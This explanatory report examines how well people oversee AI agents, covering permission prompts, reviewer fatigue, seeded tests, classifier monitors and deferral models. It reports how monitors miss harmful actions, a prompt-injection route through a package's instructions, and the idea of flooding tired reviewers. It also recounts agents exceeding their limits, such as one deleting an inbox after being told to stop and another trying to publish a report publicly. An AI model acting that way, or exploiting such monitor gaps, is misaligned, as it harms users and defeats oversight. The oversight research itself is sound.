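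A firm shouldn't choose a less reliable agent just to keep its reviewers alert. Suppose an upgrade cuts harmful actions from 100 a day to 10 and causes the reviewers' detection rate to drop from 80% to 40% (these figures are also invented). The reviewers used to miss 20 harmful actions a day and now miss 6. After a tenfold reduction in harmful actions, reviewers can miss more in total only if they were catching over 90% before. But the old detection rate is a poor guide to how much protection they provide after the upgrade.

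A well-known death involving this kind of inattention happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car's safety operator was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

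Uber had earlier put two people in each test car but removed the second operator some months before the crash, which left nobody in the car to notice that the remaining operator wasn't watching. The Board also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators afterwards, although the company had the means to. The operator's role was nominally continuous review with full coverage, but a periodic audit of the recordings could have shown how much attention the operator was really paying.

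In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with errors planted in four of them. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without any edits.

Four errors in one session are not rare, so the prevalence effect probably explains little of this. Complacency is a more likely cause, and well-written drafts may have made it worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign that its answers were accurate. Still, 20 doctors is a small group, and some may have taken less care than they would with real patients.

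### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at overseeing AI agents the longer they do it. A person who hands her work to an agent gets less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, the skills she needs to judge the agent's work. As these skills fade, she relies more on shortcuts and approves more easily. If developers then train the agent on her approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, and she will check even less.

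Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others. Researchers have directly observed experienced developers taking shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lost skill comes mostly from other automation and from general use of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence does not show that people who have supervised agents for a year catch fewer of the agents' mistakes.

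The training loop could occur without bad intent, since models trained on human approval are known to flatter their users. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

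Reviewing doesn't always weaken skill. The English mammogram readers get practice from the reading itself. The main difference may be whether the reviewer forms her own judgement or only accepts the machine's. Two of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals fit this idea. Reviewers could regularly do the underlying work without AI, and they could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Both would leave less time for reviewing other cases.

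### Seeded tests

If rarity causes misses, an organisation can make harmful items less rare by planting some. Airports plant fictional threats with a system called threat image projection, which tells screeners at once when a gun or explosive they have spotted is fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners. It is hard to establish whether it also helps them find real weapons, because the weapons they miss go unrecorded.

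Most other remedies have not worked well. Making people wait before they answer did not remove the prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations by Wolfe's group, only one of which helped people find more of the rare targets. That manipulation, short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, also caused more false alarms.

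In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the tests among the real trials, much as airports do, instead of grouping them in a single burst. Students looked for a T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the real trials. Adding 50 test trials with a T to 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets as much as a single burst did, without increasing false alarms.

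The improvement did not spread to targets that the tests left out. When students had to look for both a T and an O but every test contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. A further experiment with eye tracking suggests why, since students inspected no more letters than before but looked earlier at letters that resembled the one they met most often in the tests. If a company's tests contain only leaked passwords, its reviewers may therefore become good at spotting those but overlook a payment to the wrong account.

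Tests also use up reviewer capacity. In the eye-tracking experiment, one trial in four was a test, and detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, a gain of about a ninth. If a quarter of a reviewer's 400 daily cases were tests, she could examine only 300 real actions, and her detection rate would have to rise by a third to make up for the loss. With a gain the size of the experiment's, adding tests increases the number of real harmful actions she catches only if they make up less than about 10% of her cases.

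Four tests a day would take up 1% of her capacity. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would raise the share of harmful items in her queue from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. The experiments do not show how much so few tests would help. The hospital study isn't encouraging, because its planted cases raised the cancer rate from about 0.3% to 1% and the radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers. Even if a few tests do little to improve detection, a firm can use them to measure how often its reviewers catch harmful items.

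That measurement is accurate only if reviewers can't tell the planted actions from real ones. If planted actions always come from the same test account, reviewers will learn to recognise the account, and their scores will rise while real failures still get through. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their cases invented names and medical histories, and no radiologist reported recognising one. They found the process laborious, and they had to keep the fake cases out of the official records. A planted agent request must also look real, and it must do no damage if the reviewer approves it.

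Seeded tests can also mislead reviewers about the true failure rate. A reviewer who sees four planted actions a day and a real harmful one every two or three days may come to assume that anything suspicious is a test. If she catches 85% of the tests, her managers may conclude that she also catches 85% of real failures, but this holds only if real failures are about as easy to spot as the planted ones. The 85% figure is also weak evidence of how well she catches kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

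Inserting test cases does not necessarily work better than adding a second reader. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test should get a break, a change of task or retraining. A break makes sense after hours of work, but someone who misses tests at the start of her shift probably needs a different remedy, such as more varied tests or a clearer idea of the consequences of a miss. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the test results to rate staff. A reviewer who fears for her rating can score well by flagging everything that looks slightly odd, so her results mean little unless the firm also counts her false alarms.

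## How well people review AI agents' actions one at a time

Coding agents write and change software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Many ask for permission before they act, which makes the user a continuous reviewer who judges one action at a time. The most detailed figures on how people handle these requests come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, and include a seeded test with more than a thousand people.

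### How a permission prompt works

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a prompt. For other actions, the program shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer.

The program enforces this pause, which makes it a much stronger safeguard than telling an agent in plain words to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

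Users of Claude Code who find the prompts tiresome can get rid of many or all of them:

- They can write an *allow-rule*, which approves a type of command in advance.
- They can start a session in *bypass mode*, in which the agent acts without any prompts.
- They can confine the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated area where it can do little damage, though this takes work to set up and gets in the way of tasks that need the internet.
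- They can use *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous.

All of these leave gaps in coverage, and an allow-rule can leave a much larger gap than the user intended. For example, a user who allows every command beginning with "python" has allowed almost anything, because the Python interpreter runs any program it is given, including one the agent just wrote to delete files.

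Even when an approval prompt appears, it may not show what the action will do. Most approval prompts in products on the market show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a reviewer can read the request carefully and still not know its effects.

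The same paper examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative (some reports involved both). Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Approval fatigue can therefore reduce coverage as well as detection when people turn the prompts off instead of clicking through them.

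### What users approve and refuse

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users see only some of the requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. That includes 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules covered interpreters such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

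Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. But the approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests people miss. If one request in a thousand is harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. Similarly, the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with Viogén didn't show how carefully they checked.

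The gap between 39% and 3% is also hard to interpret. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and a developer may send one back for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as wanting a different design or having forgotten to mention a requirement. Users may also be more likely to ask for a plan when a task is difficult.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions about an agent's action depended on its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach, since a count of refusals combines the two. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only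 reflect fatigue. A program that offers "don't ask again" after a run of approvals could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

### A seeded test with 1,053 people

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

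The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and they stopped 6 that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

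If the person and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 and missed 110. The person adds 6 to the classifier's 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They caught 6, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. A person's overall detection rate therefore doesn't show how much they would add as a check behind a classifier.

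The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This drop is far steeper than any in the mammography or baggage studies. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command that late, or whether it was placed at random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked through quickly from the start.

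Even if the whole fall is real, it accounts for few of the misses. Had every tester blocked dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 misses would have remained. Shorter sessions would therefore not have helped much. Most testers approved the dangerous command while they were still fresh. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts from other work, or seen no reason to read them in a test environment. Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the prevalence effect may have contributed.

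The false-alarm rate would help explain the decline, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. Suppose they refused 3% of them early on, like ordinary users. Their d′ would then have been about 0.9, meaning they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If that ability stayed the same and only their threshold for refusing rose, their false-alarm rate would have had to drop to about 0.5% by the time they were blocking 5% of dangerous commands. If the rate stayed at 3%, they had almost lost the ability.

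In the running example, 25 reviewers who examine all 10,000 actions catch 8 of the 10 harmful ones each day. With the testers' detection rate, they would catch 1.4. Gaps in coverage reduce the number further. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts and harm is spread evenly among sessions, reviewers with that rate would stop only about 10% of harmful actions, even before counting allow-rules.

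### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, which is a reason to want a replication. The study's design is a bigger concern, because the testers had no stake in the code. Developers whose own databases are at risk might read more carefully, although deadlines might make them read less carefully. The detection rate for attentive users on their own projects could be well above 13.6%.

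The planted commands may also have been easier to notice than real failures, because they had nothing to do with the work. Anthropic's engineers are mainly concerned about actions that look like reasonable problem-solving but go beyond what the user wanted, such as searching through files for someone else's password when the agent lacks access to a service. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions of this kind from real sessions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. No group of people judged the same 52 actions, and some of them were actions that employees had refused, so the test can't show whether people or the classifier are better at reviewing.

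The engineers describe moving to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the tester study if some people check more carefully than the testers did, but we can't tell from the study how many do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. As graded by a model, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is too weak to show that auto mode prevents harm, partly because the pipeline may have flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. If it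 flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of flagged serious harm among all sessions. Users also decided for themselves whether to use auto mode at that time, and may have used it for different work.

There has been little independent scrutiny so far. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it. One of his examples is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing. He doubts that any version of auto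 mode could prevent this. A person who sees only the command would probably miss the attack too.

### A test in which overreach was common

People did much better in Yan's experiment, which had no connection with an AI company. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and refused about 6% of those they should have allowed, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They averaged eight seconds per prompt.

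This is more than four times the detection rate in Anthropic's study, but the two studies differ in many ways that could matter. Here, overreach made up 39% of the actions, the session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. The harms were also milder and more debatable. Only 7 of 34 people approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have thought the call was a good idea.

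Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, a model let through eight of the harmless actions and sent the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who saw all eighteen prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so showing only ten may have relieved little fatigue. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will review them more carefully.

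The other group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was running. This group stopped 97 of 245 cases of overreach. When a prompt appeared, they approved the overreach 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who approved every action individually and 46% for those whose prompts a model had screened. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment can't establish this. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

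The rules failed mainly because people didn't use them to make decisions in advance. "Never" rules blocked 31 cases without a prompt, and they work however tired the user is. With an "ask" rule, the outcome still depends on the user's hurried judgement.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

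Anthropic suggests experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and would mean they are still overseeing the agent. But users who approve every step can redirect the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

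The reasons for interrupting also give little evidence of safety monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same study as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. About 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

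The user must also be watching at the right moment for an interruption to prevent harm. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a person who looks away briefly can miss all of it. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen of commands for that long.

Interviews suggest that many developers don't watch AI agents as they work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, worked out plans with it and reviewed its code afterwards, but they rarely monitored it in real time. They mostly gave it small tasks, which made later review easier. Developers who assign longer tasks may behave differently.

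Their later reviews relied on shortcuts. They treated the plan as a faithful guide and passing tests as proof, skimmed the agent's outputs and explanations for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they were working with unfamiliar tools. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit". The researchers regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar tools is the riskiest shortcut, because that is where developers are least likely to notice a mistake they weren't looking for.

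### Checking finished work

A reviewer who waits until the agent has finished can consider the result as a whole. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people who knew basic Python did this kind of review. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that the checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

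Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm would therefore learn little about what reviewers have missed by asking them how sure they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test rather than approving the code by habit, but their checks often couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example could not show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have left a balance when there should have been none. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't understand what it meant.

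Seeing the agent fail may briefly help reviewers catch silent defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results, although practice could explain some of that.

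The tasks were short and their defects were planted. Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects. The study also concerns faulty code, which a developer can still correct after the agent has finished. But it does show that people can spend several minutes on a single decision and still miss the defect. Participants averaged 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it, compared with 10.8 minutes on those where they recognised it.

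### Approving plans or approving steps

Many developers would like to approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. A plan is easier to review than a list of commands because the user can compare it with what she asked for. It also requires one decision instead of dozens, so she has time to study it for several minutes.

However, a plan contains only what the agent expects to do. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Reading the plan carefully might not have warned the user, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed. Developers who trust the plan to describe everything the agent will do are least protected against this kind of failure.

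The identity from the beginning of the report gives a rough way to compare reviewing plans with approving single commands. If a quarter of harmful actions are visible in the plan (an invented figure), a person who reviews only plans covers 25% of them. To stop a larger share of harmful actions than the testers did when they approved single commands, she would have to recognise more than 54% of the harmful steps in the plans she reads. If half were visible, she would have to recognise more than 27%. Nobody has measured how many of real agents' harmful actions are visible in their plans, or how many of those reviewers recognise.

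Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. That preference may not show which arrangement protects people best, since people in Yan's experiment felt in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least.

Reviewers probably give more thought to each decision when they face fewer, larger ones, but it is uncertain whether this stops more harm. For now, the most sensible arrangement seems to be that a reviewer approves the plan, the program blocks certain actions outright, and prompts are reserved for departures from the plan and irreversible actions. In Anthropic's autonomy study, a model working from limited context classified only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public API as irreversible. If the same share applied to the 10,000 daily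 actions in the running example, one reviewer would have 80 to examine, with six minutes for each. That assumes software can pick them out reliably. Reversible actions can also do damage if nobody notices them.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning developers to approve every step, only a plan, or a plan plus any irreversible step or departure from it. The developers should work on code they care about, or lose part of their payment if a harmful action gets through. Researchers would plant one harmful action at a random point in each developer's session. Some of these actions should be visible in the plan, some arise only when the agent runs into a problem, and some be hidden in a script that looks routine. Researchers would then compare what share of the harmful actions each group stopped in time, how many harmless ones it blocked, and how many minutes it spent.

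If developers who approve single steps catch 14% of harmful actions and those using another arrangement catch 25%, the experiment needs about 200 developers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the three kinds of harmful action separately would take more developers. Giving some developers a break after 50 prompts, and changing how the prompts look for others, would help show whether approval fatigue comes from tiredness or from habit.

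## How many cases to send to reviewers who tire

If reviewers catch less as they work through more cases, sending them everything could let more harm through than sending them a selection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a small model of this for a person who approves or refuses a coding agent's actions. A program called the guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends her more of the dangerous actions, but she is also more tired by the time she reaches them.

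Turan assumes that her detection rate at the ℓth review is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is her capacity. She catches every dangerous action in her first C reviews. After that she loses two percentage points with each review until she is down to 20%, where she stays. With C = 25, she catches 98% at the 26th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan varied the threshold while running this simulated reviewer on 125 agent actions. A language model scored the actions that fixed rules couldn't settle.

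| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating 64% or 72% of the actions. Dangerous actions get past the guard at low escalation rates and past the exhausted reviewer at high ones.

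Turan is open about the weaknesses. The fatigue curve is assumed, the reviewer is simulated, and every result comes from the same 125 actions. The best rates also depend on an unusual mix of actions. Turan chose hard cases and classed as dangerous any action that should need a person's approval, so 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous. We can infer little from a rate of 64% about a service where one action in a thousand is harmful.

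Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. When a language model judged the same actions in three roles, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. It called 87 actions safe in the "pragmatic" role and 45 in the "cautious" role.

The order of the actions may also have affected the result. Under the formula, a reviewer with C = 25 who saw all 125 actions in random order would let through about 52% of the dangerous ones. Turan's figure is 57%, so the dangerous actions probably came rather late in the list, which makes escalating everything look somewhat worse than it would on average.

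The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is too generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. But correcting it would change the totals more than the comparison between escalation rates. If the reviewer were half as likely to catch a problem at every point on the curve, she would catch half as many at every escalation rate, and reviewing a good selection would still catch more than reviewing everything.

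### When less review catches more

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews. These figures are invented, but the fatigue curve is Turan's. If she reviews all 100 actions, her detection rates add up to 25 for the first 25 reviews, 23.6 for the next 40 and 7 for the last 35, which totals 55.6, or an average of about 56% per review. If she reviews only 40, the average is 94%.

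| What she reviews | Dangerous actions among them | Caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, in random order | 10 | 5.6 |
| 40 picked by a good screening program | 8 | 7.5 |
| 40 picked at random | 4 | 3.8 |
| All 100, starting with the program's 40 | 10 | 8.1 |

With the screening program, she catches about two more dangerous actions than by reviewing everything, although two of the ten never reach her. She catches the fewest with the random 40. She is as alert as with the program's 40, but six of the dangerous actions never reach her, and even an exhausted reviewer would have caught some of those. If nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, reviewing fewer of them has no benefit in the model. To beat reviewing everything in random order, the 40 must contain more than about 5.9 of the 10 dangerous actions (5.56 divided by 0.94).

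The last row has the best result. If she reviews the 40 riskiest actions first, the other 60 can't make her less alert for them, and she may still catch something among the rest. So in this model, reviewing fewer cases helps only if the selection is good and she can't review the riskiest cases first.

Live approval usually prevents that ordering because the agent requests approval as it reaches each action, and nobody knows what it will request later in the day. An auditor who has the whole day's log can sort it by risk before she starts. In the example, the auditor would find 8.1 dangerous actions after they had happened, while the live reviewer with a good screening program would stop 7.5 before they happened.

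A firm could get some of the benefit of sorting by letting requests collect for a few minutes and showing the reviewer the riskiest one first. This sorts only the requests that are waiting, and it delays the agents that made them.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much an unnecessary review reduces later detection. Once the reviewer is past her capacity, each extra case lowers her detection rate for every later dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches the 20% floor. If five dangerous actions are still to come, one more case means she catches 0.1 fewer of them on average. At a detection rate of 80%, it is therefore worth showing her an action only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 12.5%. Once she is at the floor, extra cases no longer lower her detection rate, so sending her everything is again the best choice under the formula. This result is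 an artefact of the formula, and it would not be sensible to treat an exhausted person this way.

How good the selection has to be depends on how steeply reviewers' performance declines. The next table repeats the calculation for other reviewers. The calculation for Anthropic's testers assumes they blocked 17% of dangerous commands for the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, which simplifies the reported fall. The one for the Norwegian radiologists uses the estimated decline in the share of cancers they flagged.

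| Reviewer | Average detection over the first 40 cases | Average detection over all 100 | Dangerous cases the 40 must contain, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's, with C = 25 | 94% | 56% | 5.9 |
| Turan's, with C = 50 | 100% | 76% | 7.6 |
| Like Anthropic's testers | 17% | 11% | 6.5 |
| Like the Norwegian radiologists | 88.4% | 87.9% | 9.9 |

A reviewer who declines as slowly as the radiologists did would catch more by reviewing a selection of cases than by reviewing everything only if the selection were nearly perfect. Sending her fewer cases could still make sense because it saves 60% of her time, but the firm should expect to catch a little less. For a reviewer who clicks through prompts as the testers did, a fairly good selection would be enough. A firm therefore needs to know how its own reviewers' performance declines as they review more cases before it can tell whether they are reviewing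 too much.

Several people can also share the work. If two people with C = 25 each review 50 of the 100 actions, together they catch 8.7 of the 10 dangerous ones. Four people reviewing 25 each catch all 10 between them. Turan's reviewer never recovers during a session. If a break restored her completely, one person who rested after every 25 reviews would do as well as four people, but studies of real reviewers give little reason to expect a break to help that much.

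The screening program's task in the example is easy because one action in ten is dangerous and the program can flag 40% of all actions. Where harmful actions are rare, most of what it flags will be harmless. An adversary could also flood a tiring reviewer with harmless requests to get a harmful one approved.

### Learning when to ask a person

With a fixed threshold, a fresh reviewer and an exhausted one get the same kinds of cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) proposes FALCON, a method that accounts for the reviewer's workload. FALCON is a form of *learning to defer*, in which researchers train a program to decide whether an AI system or a person should handle each case. Most earlier methods of this kind assume the person is equally accurate all day.

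FALCON decides whether to send each case to a person or leave it to the AI, based on the case itself and the number of cases she has already handled in the session. Only the cases it sends her add to that number. Because each decision affects her accuracy on later cases, the program has to learn by trial and error from whole sessions of 100 or 200 cases. It earns a point for every correct final answer.

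The budget is a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the reviewer, for example 55% and 65%. If the share falls outside these limits during training, the program is penalized, and the penalty keeps rising until the share stays within them. Without an upper limit, the program might send nearly everything to a good reviewer. The lower limit gives the reviewer some cases even if the AI is usually better.

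Unlike Turan's reviewer, the simulated person in FALCON needs to warm up. After n cases her accuracy is

w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n/p)², for n up to p

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − m))), for n above p

Here p is the number of cases after which her accuracy peaks, m is the point where it falls fastest, and k sets how steep the fall is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, her accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after five cases. It falls to about 85% by the 38th case and 70% by the 80th.

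Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, colon tissue, microscope images of collagen fibres and pictures labelled by emotion. They averaged accuracy over every division of cases between the AI and the person, from sending the person all of them to sending none. On this measure FALCON beat the best of four other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the set of images.

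The gain was larger when people tired faster. In another test on the photographs, the researchers trained the methods for one pattern of fatigue at a time. FALCON's lead was 0.8 points for a person who stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 points for one who tired normally and 5.0 points for one who tired rapidly. For the person who stayed accurate, dividing the work with the AI was no better than using the best single decision-maker. This fits the earlier table, where sending only a selection of cases helped little when the reviewer's accuracy hardly fell.

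All of these tests simulated the human decisions. The simulated person's mistakes fall at random, so she is as likely to get a clear picture wrong as a blurred one. FALCON can learn when she is tired but not which cases she is good at. Every case tires her equally, and she doesn't recover until the session ends. On the photographs, her accuracy eventually falls to between 40% and 50%, a much steeper decline than any in the field studies of specialists.

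Zhang and colleagues took one curve from real readers, the radiologists in Cowley and Gale's 1997 study of mammogram reading, whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods when another simulated person, who labelled colon tissue, declined in the same way. But the much larger English study found no significant fall in cancer detection over 200 cases, so this curve may not be typical of radiologists either.

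FALCON would also need a different reward before a firm could use it to oversee agents, one that penalizes a missed harmful action much more than a false alarm. Its current reward treats all mistakes alike, and if 0.1% of actions were harmful, a program that approved every action would be right 99.9% of the time.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, account for the cost of errors and for teams of reviewers, but not for fatigue. Their method, DeCCaF, first learns from past decisions how likely each reviewer is to be right about each kind of case, giving costly mistakes more weight. It then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's fraud alerts, to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF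 reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though in one of six scenarios it did no better than random assignment. Each analyst was as accurate on the last case as on the first, so the method respects a workload limit but doesn't work out what that limit should be. Alves and colleagues also warn that a skilled analyst who gets all the hardest cases may look worse than her colleagues. They suggest assigning everyone some cases at random, to compare analysts fairly and to give the program new data.

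### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

In these models a reviewer always gets through the cases she receives, even if she reviews them badly. In practice, cases may arrive faster than she can review them. Suppose software sends 440 cases a day to the reviewer in the running example, who can examine 400. The backlog grows by 40 a day. After 20 working days, 800 cases are waiting, and a new case waits two days to be reviewed. She can keep up only if she shortens each review from 72 seconds to about 65 or someone lets her skip cases. Otherwise the firm has to add reviewers or slow the agents down.

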